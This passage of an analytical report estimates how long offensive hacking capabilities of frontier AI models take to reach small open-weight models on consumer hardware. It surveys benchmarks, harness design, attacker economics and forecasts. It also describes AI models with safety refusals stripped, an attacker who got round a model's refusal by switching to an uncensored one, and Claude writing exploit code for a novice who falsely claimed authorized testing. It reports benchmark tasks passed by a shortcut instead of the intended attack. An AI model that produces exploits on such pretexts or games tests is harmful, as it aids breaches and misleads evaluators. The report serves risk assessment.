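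Reviewing code is only part of an attack. The models had the source code, which an outsider attacking a company's private website usually lacks, and they did not have to prove that the flaws were exploitable. The result is therefore evidence that the lag is short for spotting possible flaws in web code, but it gives little information about the lag for writing exploits.

### Attacking web applications

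McGrath tested whether small models could carry out simple attacks on Juice Shop, a practice web shop with deliberate flaws. The tasks included logging in without a valid password, opening another customer's shopping basket and downloading restricted files. Each of six models attempted all eight tasks 100 times, for a total of 4,800 runs.

The deliberately basic harness gave the models a tool for sending web requests, a tool for encoding text, and a one-sentence instruction to act as a penetration tester. They had 5 to 10 turns per task and a context window of 8,192 tokens. Gemma 4 31B succeeded in 98.5 percent of attempts and Qwen3.5-27B in 97.5 percent.

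The older Qwen3-32B, released in April 2025, succeeded in 85.4 percent of 800 attempts. It failed 117 times, compared with 20 for the newer Qwen3.5-27B, even though it has more parameters. It also took almost three times as long per attempt. Better training therefore made more difference here than a slightly larger size.

The high scores are flawed evidence. All six models already knew about Juice Shop, which is popular training material. One task was meant to test a difficult way of forging a login token. Because it checked only whether the models reached the protected page, they almost always passed by logging in as an administrator and using an ordinary token.

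McGrath also dropped some of the hardest tasks from the final scores. In three of them, the model had to extract information from a database whose structure it did not know, using each answer to plan the next request. Qwen3.5-27B failed all 256 attempts. Including those failures would lower its success rate from 97.5 to 74 percent.

The harness may have caused some of these failures, because it had no memory system and little room for context. McGrath reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, solved all the tasks in under ten minutes. But Claude Code could also write and run its own programs, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the model. The benchmark did not test a closed model under the same conditions, so its results cannot be used to measure the lag.

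MindFort's NexBench is a harder test and includes closed models. *Introducing NexBench* (Gupta, 2026) describes an isolated web environment with flaws that range from trivial to complex, some of which an agent can combine. Each run lasts at most five hours. A separate judge agent then repeats every attack, and a finding counts only if the attack works again. Confirmed findings earn one point for low severity, two for medium and three for high.

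Qwen3.8-27B had 45 confirmed findings, the same number as GPT-5.5. Veiseh tested a modified copy whose safety refusals someone had removed, so refusals should not have lowered its score. But the two totals come from different numbers of runs, three for Qwen3.8-27B and five for GPT-5.5. Dividing Gupta's totals by the number of runs gives a fairer comparison:

| Model | Runs | Findings per run | High-severity findings per run | Average points per run | Best run | Tokens per run |
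| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3 | 15.0 | 3.0 | 26 | 28 | 2.3 million |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 9.0 | 3.8 | 20 | 41 | 17.6 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 13.6 | 7.6 | 31 | 45 | 15.6 million |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 31 | 33 | 20.3 million |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 2 | 11.0 | 5.5 | 25 | 29 | 19.7 million |

Qwen3.8-27B found more flaws per run than any of the other four models and earned more points per run on average than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's average probably understates its ability, because MindFort's totals can include runs at lower reasoning settings. GPT-5.5's best run was much better than any of Qwen3.8-27B's three runs.

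The small model's main shortcoming was that only 9 of its 45 findings (20 percent) were high-severity, compared with 56 percent for Opus 4.8 and 60 percent for GLM-5.3. High-severity findings often required combining several weaknesses, and Veiseh thinks a 27-billion-parameter model loses track of such a combination sooner than a larger model does.

Small differences in NexBench scores mean little. Grok 4.6 scored 114 points and the newer Grok 4.7 scored 70, each in a single run. The totals also add up findings from separate runs, so they may count the same flaw more than once. GPT-5.5, one of the models tested, also judged the results, which could favour findings that it can easily reproduce.

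Qwen3.8-27B's clearest advantage may be its low token use. It used about an eighth as many tokens per run as GPT-5.5, which makes repeated attempts on a home computer more practical. Repeated attempts would help less if the model found the same simple flaws each time.

GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April, 113 days (just under four months) before Qwen3.8-27B. That is a reasonable estimate of the lag for finding many simple web flaws, but older closed models might have done equally well. Qwen3.8-27B did not match GPT-5.5's best run, which scored 41 points. The lag at that level was at least five and a half months by 7 October, when MindFort last updated the results.

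### High-memory computers

A computer with 128 GB of memory can hold larger models, such as a heavily compressed GLM-5.3-Flash, but there is even less evidence about their cyber capabilities. In NexBench, GLM-5.3-Flash did almost as well as the full GLM-5.3, with 11 findings per run compared with 12.5. Its best run earned 29 points, only one more than Qwen3.8-27B's best, although it found a larger number of serious flaws.

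That comparison may not hold on a home computer, because compressing GLM-5.3-Flash enough to fit in memory could remove much of its ability. The small Qwen model needs much less compression and leaves far more memory for context.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash looks more promising. It now leads Veiseh's chart, which includes closed models, with 135 confirmed findings, 89 of them high-severity. That score is for the full model, so it doesn't show how well a compressed copy would do. Unsloth's 1-bit version kept much of the model's ability on long programming tasks. If a compressed copy also did nearly as well as the full model on NexBench, the high-memory tier could be far ahead of a single gaming card.

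Larger models do not do better on every task. Nemotron 3 Super has about 87 billion parameters by McGrath's count, too many to fit on a gaming card at 4 bits each. It succeeded in 92 percent of his simple web attacks, and three models with 24 to 31 billion parameters did better.

### What a good harness can replace

A good harness can help a small model by dividing a large job into parts that fit its context. When Nohl gave Gemma 4 the whole code review in one prompt, it stopped following its instructions and produced an incomplete report. Splitting the review into separate tasks raised its findings from 12 to 17, including three real flaws that the larger models had missed.

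The same change helped the larger models more. Opus 4.6 went from 22 findings to 43, and GLM-5 went from 28 to 54 before Nohl removed duplicates. The better harness, which used several prompts instead of one, widened the gap between Gemma 4 and Opus 4.6 from 10 findings to 26.

A weaker model with a harness can still match or beat a stronger model without one. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reported 49 possible flaws when its harness divided the work into separate tasks, more than twice as many as Opus 4.6 reported with one prompt. An expert with a small model may therefore do as well as a beginner with a large one, but the harness does not shorten the lag when both models use it.

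Dividing the work into separate tasks can also cause a model to miss flaws. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B missed a leak of bank identification data because the relevant file was in one task and the check for such leaks was in another. Serious flaws often involve several parts of a program, so this approach may be especially likely to miss them.

The laptop in Nohl's test also relied on Claude, running in the cloud, to plan the tasks and later combine the results into a report. The same local model found different flaws depending on whether Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the plan. Nohl thinks GLM-5 could do the whole job without a closed service, but it is too large for the laptop.

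Better tools might have improved McGrath's results too. Qwen3-Coder could correctly describe how to open another customer's basket, but it often kept requesting its own basket instead and passed the task only 57 percent of the time. A harness could detect the repetition and prompt the model to try something else. McGrath cites a study in which defining tools more precisely was enough to improve penetration-testing agents' performance by 14 percent.

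A harness seems to help less with finding and combining serious flaws. MindFort's harness gave every model a browser, an isolated environment and a manager agent to plan the work, but Qwen3.8-27B still found fewer high-severity flaws per run than most of the larger models. A harness designed for that model might do better than this general one.

Some claims about harnesses are based on tests of stronger models than their wording suggests. Nohl cites Niels Provos, a security researcher who argues that finding flaws depends on organizing the work rather than on having the best model. Provos's harness found the same 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Anthropic had reported finding with Mythos Preview. But it used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, so the result does not show that a model on a gaming card could have found the flaw.

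Using several models may help more than improving the harness for one. Nohl grouped the flaws from both applications into 53 categories, only two of which were found by all four models. Lebovic reached a similar conclusion in *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities* (2026), which tested two large open-weight models on ten penetration-testing scenarios with limits of 5 million and 25 million tokens. A perfect score required a model to find and exploit the flaw without help. DeepSeek V4 Pro was weaker on its own than GLM-5.1, but its different approach made the two more capable together.

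Both of Lebovic's models need servers. A home user could apply the same idea by running two small models one after the other, which would take more time but no more memory. The gain would probably be largest for flaws that one model can find alone, since neither model gets better at long attacks.

### Lags by capability

Where nobody has compared a small model with a closed one, the lag for open-weight models of any size gives a minimum.

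The table covers models that fit on one gaming card after quantization. "Between tested models" means the lag could be longer if an earlier closed model reached the same level, or shorter if an earlier small model did. "Not surveyed" means results for small models may exist, so it does not indicate a failure.

| Capability and level | Best consumer-size result | Closed model for comparison | Lag or lower bound |
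| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General ability: 52 on the August 2026 index | Qwen3.8-27B, August 2026 | GPT-5.4, March 2026, at the latest | At least 5 months |
| Reviewing web code: number of possible flaws | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B: 49 and 34, unconfirmed | Claude Opus 4.6: 43 and 26, unconfirmed | 2 to 3 months between tested models |
| Simple attacks on a practice web shop | Gemma 4 31B: 98.5% | None under the same conditions | Unknown |
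| Web attacks: confirmed flaws of any severity | Qwen3.8-27B: 15 per run | GPT-5.5: 9 per run | Just under 4 months between tested models |
| Web attacks: 41 points in the best NexBench run | Not reached; Qwen3.8-27B scored 28 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | At least 5.5 months |
| Reproducing known flaws: 83.8% on CyberGym | No full score; Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 21 of 30 attempts on ten tasks | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | At least 2 months |
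| Short cyber tasks, including puzzles: Opus 4.6's level in AISI's tests | Not surveyed | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | At least 4 months |
| Writing exploits: Mythos Preview's level on ExploitBench | Not surveyed | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Almost 8 months or more, if no small model has matched it unnoticed |
| Attacking networks: finishing AISI's 32 steps once | Not surveyed | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | At least 3.6 months |

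## From a capable local model to real attacks

An attacker who runs a model on their own computer gets privacy and access that nobody can cut off, but the model is slower and less capable. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the alternatives, which include renting a server for an open-weight model, paying a company that hosts one, hijacking a stranger's model server, or using a closed model through an ordinary, stolen or resold account. As of early December 2026, there was no publicly confirmed attack using a model on the attacker's own computer, although such an attack would be hard to identify.

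### Local and hosted models compared

Saving money is rarely a good reason to run a model at home. At the prices AISI used, a $6,000 graphics card costs as much as 5,000 full network attacks with DeepSeek V4-Pro or 130 with GLM-5.2, and it is too small to run either model. Someone who already owns a gaming PC pays only for electricity, but may still save little. Running a 500-watt computer for nine hours, an optimistic time for a network attack at home, costs about 90 cents at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with about $1.20 for an attack with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

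Renting a server makes sense mainly for heavy users. GLM-5.3 fits on a server with eight data-centre cards, which costs $576 a day at an assumed $3 per card per hour. The same money would pay for 12 or 13 network runs at GLM-5.2's price.

Hosted models are also faster, and an attacker can run many copies at once, but this matters less because the model often writes the attacker's tools and ordinary software does the repetitive work. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* analyses prompt logs and files that attackers accidentally left exposed. One French-speaking attacker used AI to build a fast scanner and a program for collecting passwords and keys. The target list had 9,180 hosts, and the attacker's files contained data from 54 of them. In iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op*, an investigator of a similar campaign says that Claude helped to build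 and repair the tools but did not directly deliver the exploits. A slow model on a home computer could build and repair such tools overnight.

Secrecy is a stronger reason to run a model locally. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* notes that hosted services have central monitoring and abuse prevention, which local models lack. But running the model locally hides only the prompts. The victim's network receives the same traffic wherever the model runs, and the agent software may keep a full record on the attacker's disk.

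Access to a hosted model can also end without warning. Fishbein's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* reports a search of files on a malware-scanning site for the keys that programs use to reach AI services. The search found 647 keys, of which only three still worked. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer to comply with a US export-control order, which the government lifted on 30 June.

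| Route | Models available | Cost to the attacker | Who can see the prompts | What can end access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own gaming PC | Small open-weight models | Hardware and electricity | Nobody else, unless they get into the computer | Loss of the computer |
| Rented server | Largest open-weight models | Hourly rent | Usually nobody else, but the rental company has account details | Account closure |
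| Hosted open model | Largest open-weight models | Price per token, sometimes free | The hosting company | A ban, though other hosts offer the same model |
| Hijacked model server | Whatever the owner's hardware can run | Almost nothing | The owner, if they check | The owner secures the server |
| Stolen or resold closed access | Strongest models on sale | Nothing, or the reseller's price | The developer and any reseller | A ban, a cancelled key or stricter filters |

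Downloaded models can carry malware. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes five supposedly uncensored models that were rigged to infect the people who ran them. They had 2,428 downloads by 27 November, and three of the five had "cyber" in their names.

### Which attackers need consumer hardware

State hacking groups and wealthy criminal gangs are not limited to consumer hardware, because they can buy or rent servers. Most ordinary criminals are not limited to it either, as long as they can use hosted models. Fishbein rates each route to a model from 0 to 5 on how well it serves an attacker. Hijacked servers score 5 for cost, token quota and lack of refusals, and 3 for the capability of their models.

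For some attacks, a hosted model is more discreet than a local one. The malware LameHug sends its requests to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on Hugging Face's hosted service. The attacker could run a compressed copy of that model on a gaming card at home, but every infected computer would then have to contact that home, directly or through a relay. Running the model on the victim's computer avoids this but requires a powerful machine. Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware* examines a proof of concept that used a 20-billion-parameter open-weight model. Splunk ran it on a virtual machine with 16 GB of memory and noted that this was more than a standard computer offers.

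Attackers are limited to consumer hardware if they cannot risk any company seeing their prompts and lack the money or skill to run a private server, or if they are working inside a network with no internet connection. Probably few attackers are in either position today. Their number would grow if AI companies got better at detecting misuse, because banned users would have fewer alternatives.

### The OALABS case

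The best-documented case of a low-skilled attacker involved two closed models. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* draws on more than 1,000 recorded sessions from a server that the attacker had broken into and was using to attack others. He mainly used Anthropic's coding agent with Claude Opus 4.5, but also OpenAI's with GPT-5.2-Codex. He had not paid for the Claude installation, which someone copied in February 2026 from a software developer's compromised server to one the attacker controlled.

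The logs and other files document breaches of at least 14 companies. The attacker presented the work as authorized security testing and often gave only vague instructions. Claude researched the exposed services, wrote the exploit code and collected the data. Across all those sessions, Claude reported nine policy violations and the OpenAI model one. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) adds that nothing in the logs confirms that the attacker made money from the stolen data. He also used the same server to have Claude edit his CV, which revealed his name.

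Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that this attacker could now get the same results with Qwen 3.6 running locally. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late November 2025 and Alibaba released its small Qwen3.6 models in April 2026, so the lag for this kind of attack would be about five months.

Uren gives no test results for this claim. McGrath's tests offer only partial support, because the earlier Qwen3.5-27B handled simple web attacks well but never managed to extract data from an unfamiliar database. An expert could have helped it, whereas the OALABS attacker relied on the model for expertise. Uren writes that open-weight models speed up expert users' work but cannot yet run fully automated campaigns.

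OALABS is more cautious than Uren. Its editor thinks a less restrictive model such as Kimi could probably repeat the attacks, but the large Kimi models need servers. Uren's claim has become more plausible since August, when the much stronger Qwen3.8-27B came out. Researchers could test it by giving a small model the attacker's original prompts and copies of the vulnerable software.

### Open models in real attacks

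Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has provided the strongest official evidence that attackers use open models. In November, its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* described attacks since September that used automated hacking frameworks, most of them built for authorized security testing. The agency attributed the attacks' low cost largely to such frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). This wording groups open models with resellers, which sell access to other companies' models, so it does not show how many attacks used open models or where those models ran.

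Artex attracted the most attention of any framework, and the FBI says both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (YAC News, 2026) reports that Artex took over an outdated server in 35 minutes for €2 in a laboratory test by the Dutch cyber agency. At that price, few attackers would need to buy hardware to save money. According to *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026), some of the attacks the British agency saw caused downtime, and others gave intruders a foothold for later activity.

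The closest documented case to local use comes from the security company Sysdig. In *LLMjacking evolved*, Clark (2026) describes someone who used a stranger's unprotected model server in June to power an automated attack tool. The tool requested at least seven models by name, three closed and four open-weight. The open-weight models included ones with 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters, which would easily fit on a gaming card. However, the tool attacked only private practice systems, and Clark says its purpose is unclear. Zenity Labs' *Bring your own agent* reports that someone tried to use another hijacked server against a real target, but Zenity's sensors blocked the attempt.

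After a censored model refused to help find flaws in apps on the messaging service Telegram, one attacker in the Cisco Talos logs succeeded with an uncensored model and stole a database with more than 1,300 users. Talos does not identify the model or say where it ran. The security training company SANS considers it likely that attackers already use open-weight models to avoid commercial restrictions, but it infers this from a case in which defenders ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers.

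The lack of a confirmed local case is weak evidence that local use is rare. Much of what is known comes from AI companies, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that Anthropic can see only misuse of its own models. Capable attackers may choose open models to avoid this monitoring. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) summarises the Talos logs as evidence that hackers mostly use closed models, but the logs come mainly from coding tools that use cloud models, which may partly explain the finding.

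### Reasons to expect less harm than the benchmarks suggest

Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, doubts that high benchmark scores will quickly lead to more damaging crime. He discusses a test by the consultancy Booz Allen in which models try to take over a simulated Windows network. By his reading of the charts, two closed models succeeded reliably and GLM-5.2 occasionally. He assumes that the network had no active defenders or security controls, as in most such tests, and notes that the results don't include costs.

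He argues mainly that criminals have little reason to develop new exploits, because they want easy money and can still get it through flaws that have been public for years. When he wrote in mid-September, he had seen no increase in attacks through previously unknown flaws.

Breach statistics partly support him. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites Verizon's 2025 figures. In 20 percent of breaches, attackers first got in by exploiting a flaw, in 22 percent by abusing credentials and in 16 percent by phishing. The security company Mandiant found that exploits accounted for a higher share, 33 percent of the cases where it could identify how attackers got in. Most of these break-ins did not need an exploit, even one that AI could produce for free.

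Pesoli and colleagues also distinguish a flaw from a working attack. In 2024, one broker offered up to $3 million for a reliable way to break into Chrome on real devices. An exploit that succeeds a few times on a benchmark is worth much less.

Expertise still matters. Talos found that skilled attackers used AI to build sophisticated platforms, while novices usually built limited tools they could not improve. One novice, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions, understood so little of the attack software that he needed the model for every repair. The OALABS attacker did much better with similarly little skill, so an attacker's inexperience does not always protect the victims.

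Sanabria suggested that even a five-figure sum might discourage attackers, but AISI's network runs cost $85 or less, which somewhat weakens his point. He also expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it can carry out whole attacks, so his argument is more about when the harm will come than whether it will.

Benchmark results can also overstate a model's ability because they include the work of its harness, the software built around it. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, built a flaw-finding system around a model with only 1.2 billion parameters, running on consumer hardware. The complete system found all nine flaws that the researchers had planted. When they removed the hand-built parts, which included a pattern detector and a collection of prepared exploits, the model could not trigger any of the nine and pointed to the right line of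 code for only two.

Riegler and colleagues also cite a study in which an open-weight model with an automatically improved harness found ten previously unknown flaws in a web browser. That search used 192 data-centre processors for a week. A small model in a well-designed system can therefore be more dangerous than its own scores suggest, but some results achieved with downloadable models still require far more computing power than a home user has.

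### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

In early October, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos Preview had been an open-weight model in April. He thought there would have been more incidents as existing trends accelerated, but no sudden jump in risk. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and little had visibly changed in the month after its release.

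After a wave of critical flaws became public in October, Lambert wrote on the 30th that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it. He added that "fine" may have been the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. He still thinks people often overestimate what a single exploit can do. For example, the Firefox exploit that Ament and colleagues built with GLM-5.3 works only if the victim visits a malicious website.

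The official warnings also grew stronger. On 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws found. Three weeks later, the agency said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. This may be compatible with what the experts had seen, because the agency's statement concerns automated attacks on familiar weaknesses rather than the many newly found flaws.

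The autumn attacks support Sanabria's view of how criminals work. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses were new and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. But old flaws can do more damage when an agent searches for them cheaply and continuously, so harm could grow even if attackers keep relying on them. So far, the evidence fits Lambert's prediction of an acceleration fairly well.

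The release of GLM-5.3's weights just before the rise began is only weak evidence that the model caused it. Attackers were also adopting Artex and similar frameworks, and attacks on familiar weaknesses do not require a model that can write browser exploits.

### The lag from capability to use

Let U(s) be the date of the first attack that uses a skill at level s on consumer hardware. The full lag from the first closed model to local use is then

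U(s) − C(s) = [H(s) − C(s)] + [U(s) − H(s)]

The first part is the consumer lag in capability. The second part, which cannot be negative, is the time attackers take to start using the skill after a small enough model has it. Attacks through hosted models can come much earlier. The OALABS attacker controlled a Claude installation less than three months after Anthropic released Opus 4.5.

Adoption could take a long time if hosted models remain cheap and older methods keep working. Attackers also have to deal with defenders, who are absent from most tests. But attackers who already have a working tool could adopt a new model almost immediately. The tool Clark describes could switch between closed and open-weight models, so its owner could try a better small model the day it came out.

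Real attacks may also require less skill than a benchmark measures, especially if an expert or a good harness makes up for the model's weaknesses. The first harmful use of small models could therefore come before any of them matches Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Such use would show that a lower level of skill had reached small models quickly, but it would not be evidence that they had reached Mythos Preview's level.

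Attacks also take time to discover. The copy of the attacker's server in the OALABS case dates from February, but the public learned of the case in June. If investigators take four months to find and report the first local attack, the measured lag will be four months too long.

Computers recovered from attackers would provide the most direct measurement, because session logs can show which model an agent used and whether it ran on the same machine. Investigators would need to report how many computers they examined as well as the striking cases. If they examined 30 chosen at random and found no local models, the true share of attackers using them could still be as high as about 10 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Real samples wouldn't be random, because they would contain a disproportionate number of careless attackers.

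Decoy model servers can show which models attackers request. GreyNoise's *Threat actors actively targeting LLMs* reports 91,403 attack sessions on such decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. But the decoys attract people looking for free computing and reveal nothing about attackers who run models on their own hardware.

Incident responders can measure how soon attackers exploit a flaw after its fix appears, and how many break-ins use previously unknown flaws. A change in either figure soon after the release of a capable small model would suggest that attackers were using it, but only evidence from the attacker's side could confirm that the model ran locally.

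## Forecasting when a new capability will reach consumer hardware

A model that writes exploits as well as Claude Mythos Preview will probably fit on a gaming graphics card in 2027. A forecast built from the measured lags gives a median date of July 2027, with an 80 percent chance of a date between late January 2027 and mid-October 2028. The range is wide mainly because nobody has measured how long small models take to learn this skill once a large open-weight model has it.

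### When the parts can be added

The time a new capability takes to reach consumer hardware is the wait for any open-weight model to have it, plus the further wait for one that fits on a gaming graphics card. This sum is exact only if both waits are measured at the same score on the same test. A forecast has to take at least one of these waits from other skills or other tests, so its total is an estimate.

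The sum can also be too long, because the two parts don't have to happen one after the other. A developer can train a small model directly on a closed model's outputs without waiting for a large open-weight model. If that small model is the first open-weight model to reach the level, the second part is zero. DeepSeek came close to this when it released its large R1 model and a 32-billion-parameter version, both in January 2025. A forecast that added a typical wait for the smaller version would have been too late.

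Developers of small models probably did not distil Mythos Preview directly, since the public could not use it and Anthropic saw no attempts to distil it. They have had a comparable teacher model only since late August 2026, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3, so it is reasonable to add the two parts in this case.

Adding the ends of two ranges usually makes the total range too wide. In July 2026, the blogger solresol estimated 4 to 8 months from closed models to open weights and another 10 to 20 months to consumer graphics cards, for a total of 14 to 28 months. The total reaches 28 months only if both parts are as slow as possible. If the two parts vary independently, their half-widths of 2 and 5 months combine as

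√(2² + 5²) ≈ 5.4 months

That gives a total of about 16 to 26 months. The simple sum is more accurate if the same cause, such as a general slowdown in AI research, would delay both parts.

A forecast needs to include separate time for quantization only if compression makes a model worse at writing exploits, because developers would then need a slightly better model to make up for the loss.

### Mythos Preview's exploit-writing on a gaming card

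The level that a model on consumer hardware would have to match is Mythos Preview's result on ExploitBench, where it wrote complete exploits in 56 of 410 attempts. The hardest part of the test is escaping the sandbox in V8, a JavaScript engine. The sandbox is meant to contain the damage when someone exploits a flaw in the engine, and Anthropic calls escaping it a "capability cliff". In the first round of tests, no model before Claude Opus 4.6 made progress even inside the sandbox, and only Mythos Preview could reliably escape it.

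Sudden jumps in exploit scores make the date harder to predict. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, completed no exploits in July, while the much smaller GLM-5.3 completed 50 about a month later. A model small enough for consumer hardware could make a similar jump from one version to the next, so a score of zero today is weak evidence that success is years away.

The simplest forecast applies the 6-to-12-month lag that Epoch AI found for general ability. Counting from 7 April 2026, a match would come between October 2026 and April 2027. No match was known by early December, so the lag is longer than eight months unless a small model has reached that level untested. That seems unlikely, since Qwen3.8-27B found fewer than half as many serious web flaws per run as GLM-5.3.

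The two-part forecast uses these inputs:

| Part | Evidence | Months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From Mythos Preview to a large open-weight model | GLM-5.3 came within a few successes in late August 2026 | Just under 5 |
| From there to a model that fits on a gaming card | 2 to 4 months for general ability; 15 to 16 months by the densing law | 10, with an 80 percent range of 4 to 25 |
| Allowance for quantization | Fast compression, but no measurements on exploit-writing | 0, or up to 2 if it does damage |

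Only the second part, the lag between open-weight release and consumer hardware, is still uncertain. The low estimate is 2 to 4 months, because Qwen3.8-27B scored within a point of GLM-5.2 on a general index 59 days after GLM-5.2 was released, and subtracting the open-weight lag from the consumer lag in 2025 and early 2026 leaves about 3 to 4 months. The high estimate of 16 months comes from the densing law, the trend towards smaller models reaching the same scores. Exploit-writing is harder than most of what a general index measures, but post-training can improve it faster than the densing law implies. The forecast therefore uses a median of 10 months, halfway between 4 and 16.

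The calculation treats the wait as lognormal, which means that waiting 2.5 times as long as the median is as likely as waiting 2.5 times less. Let F(t) be the chance, judged in August, that the wait would be at most t months. About 3.25 months have since passed without a known match, so the updated chance is

P(t) = [F(t) − F(3.25)] / [1 − F(3.25)]

The end of 2027 is 16 months after GLM-5.3's release. F(16) is 0.745 and F(3.25) is 0.058, so the chance of a match by then is (0.745 − 0.058) / (1 − 0.058), or 73 percent.

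The table shows how the forecast changes with the assumed wait between the large and the small model:

| Assumed median wait after GLM-5.3 | By end of April 2027 | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | Median date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months, as for general ability | 73% | 96% | 99% | Late February 2027 |
| 10 months, the main forecast | 34% | 73% | 92% | July 2027 |
| 16 months, as under the densing law | 16% | 49% | 78% | Early January 2028 |

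This assumption affects the forecast more than any other. Changing it from 4 to 16 months moves the median date by more than ten months, while allowing two months for quantization moves it only from July to September 2027. The probabilities depend on a judgement about the median and the spread, so they are less precise than they look. Running a 4-bit copy of the best small model on ExploitBench could improve them considerably. If the model completed even a few exploits, the shorter wait would become much more plausible.

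### High-memory computers

A computer with 128 GB of memory may reach that capability sooner. 机器之心's *国产安全大模型的最强扫地僧！跨越从发现到利用漏洞的天堑* (2026) describes MopMonk-DS-1.0-Preview, a security model that a Chinese team announced on 27 November. The team trained it from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model that fits in 128 GB only when heavily compressed. MopMonk solved 211 ExploitGym tasks, or 24.3 percent, nearly 60 percent more than the original model. Mythos Preview had solved 17.5 percent of a slightly larger set of tasks.

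A compressed copy would match Mythos Preview if it solved about 152 of the 869 tasks, or 72 percent of what the full model solved. It is unclear whether it could do so. Versions of Qwen3.8-27B stored at 2.5 bits with ordinary methods kept 42 to 75 percent of its performance on long tasks, but larger models seem to lose less performance when compressed.

The two ExploitGym results may also come from runs with different time limits and harnesses, and ExploitGym covers more kinds of software than ExploitBench. A reasonable guess is a 50% chance of a match on a 128 GB computer by the end of April 2027.

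### A capability that first appears today

For a new capability, the open-weight lag and the wait for a smaller model are both still uncertain. The open-weight lag in cyber has been about 4 to 7 months in 2026. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research found open models about 5.7 months behind on the length of hacking tasks they could complete. Adding the same 10-month wait for a smaller model gives a median total of 15 to 16 months, with an 80 percent range of roughly 9 to 31 months.

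The lag should be shorter for skills that need little stored knowledge and that a program can score, because developers can train small models on them directly. For finding simple web flaws, for example, the lag between tested models was under four months. For long network attacks, even large open-weight models have sometimes lagged by more than seven months, so the upper half of the range is more realistic.

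### Published forecasts

Most forecasts about Mythos Preview are about when other companies or open-weight models would catch up, so they can already be partly checked. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, according to SC Magazine UK's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. OpenAI had a comparable model the same month, and Z.ai came close to matching Mythos Preview at writing exploits within five months.

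In April, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* estimated that open models reproduce a closed laboratory's capabilities after 6 to 18 months. GLM-5.3 arrived around the fast end of that range, five to six months after Anthropic's private tests. The article also guessed that Mythos Preview might have 8 trillion parameters and that running a model of that size would take about 100 data-centre cards, costing around $10,000 a day. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench with less than a tenth of that parameter count, and it runs on eight cards. The article correctly expected good training in programming to account for most of the skill, but it overestimated the hardware an attacker would need.

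Citizen Hacker's *How long until Mythos-level capability is generally available?*, also from April, gave an 85 percent chance that open-weight models would fully match Mythos Preview before the end of 2026. A full match meant reaching Mythos Preview's scores on three tests: 94.5 percent on graduate-level science questions, 77.8 percent on the software test SWE-bench Pro, and 83.1 percent on CyberGym. GLM-5.3 passed the CyberGym threshold in August with 84.5 percent.

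The forecast extended the trend in the best available scores, and Citizen Hacker's *The Metric* acknowledges that this trend rests on only five or six data points. The forecast also relied on a fall in the lag from 440 to 106 days, measured on an older software test that Citizen Hacker itself lists as contaminated. The forecast did well on cyber, but 85 percent was probably too high a probability to base on such thin data. The website's question is when anyone with a graphics card could do what Mythos Preview does, but the open-weight models it tracks mostly need servers.

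Solresol's forecast is the most useful for consumer hardware because it gives a date for each stage. Solresol expected open-weight models with serious cyber skills between April and August 2027, and Mythos-level models on consumer graphics cards in 2028 or possibly 2029. GLM-5.3 arrived 7 to 12 months before the first forecast window. Solresol admits to a poor record and says past predictions were consistently too cautious.

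The error came mainly from the start date. Solresol treated Mythos Preview as a specialised system and assumed that general models from OpenAI and Google would not match it until the end of 2026. Counting 14 to 28 months from then gives February 2028 to April 2029. Counting from April 2026 gives June 2027 to August 2028, which fits the forecast above fairly well.

In *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, Pateder forecasts that this ability will reach ordinary laptops by 2029, starting with machines that cost about $1,000. Pateder projects separate trends for closed models, open-weight models and models that fit on a laptop, using a general index and assuming that open-weight models lag by about four months. Laptops at that price have less memory than the hardware in either consumer tier, so the forecast is compatible with a 2027 date for gaming cards.

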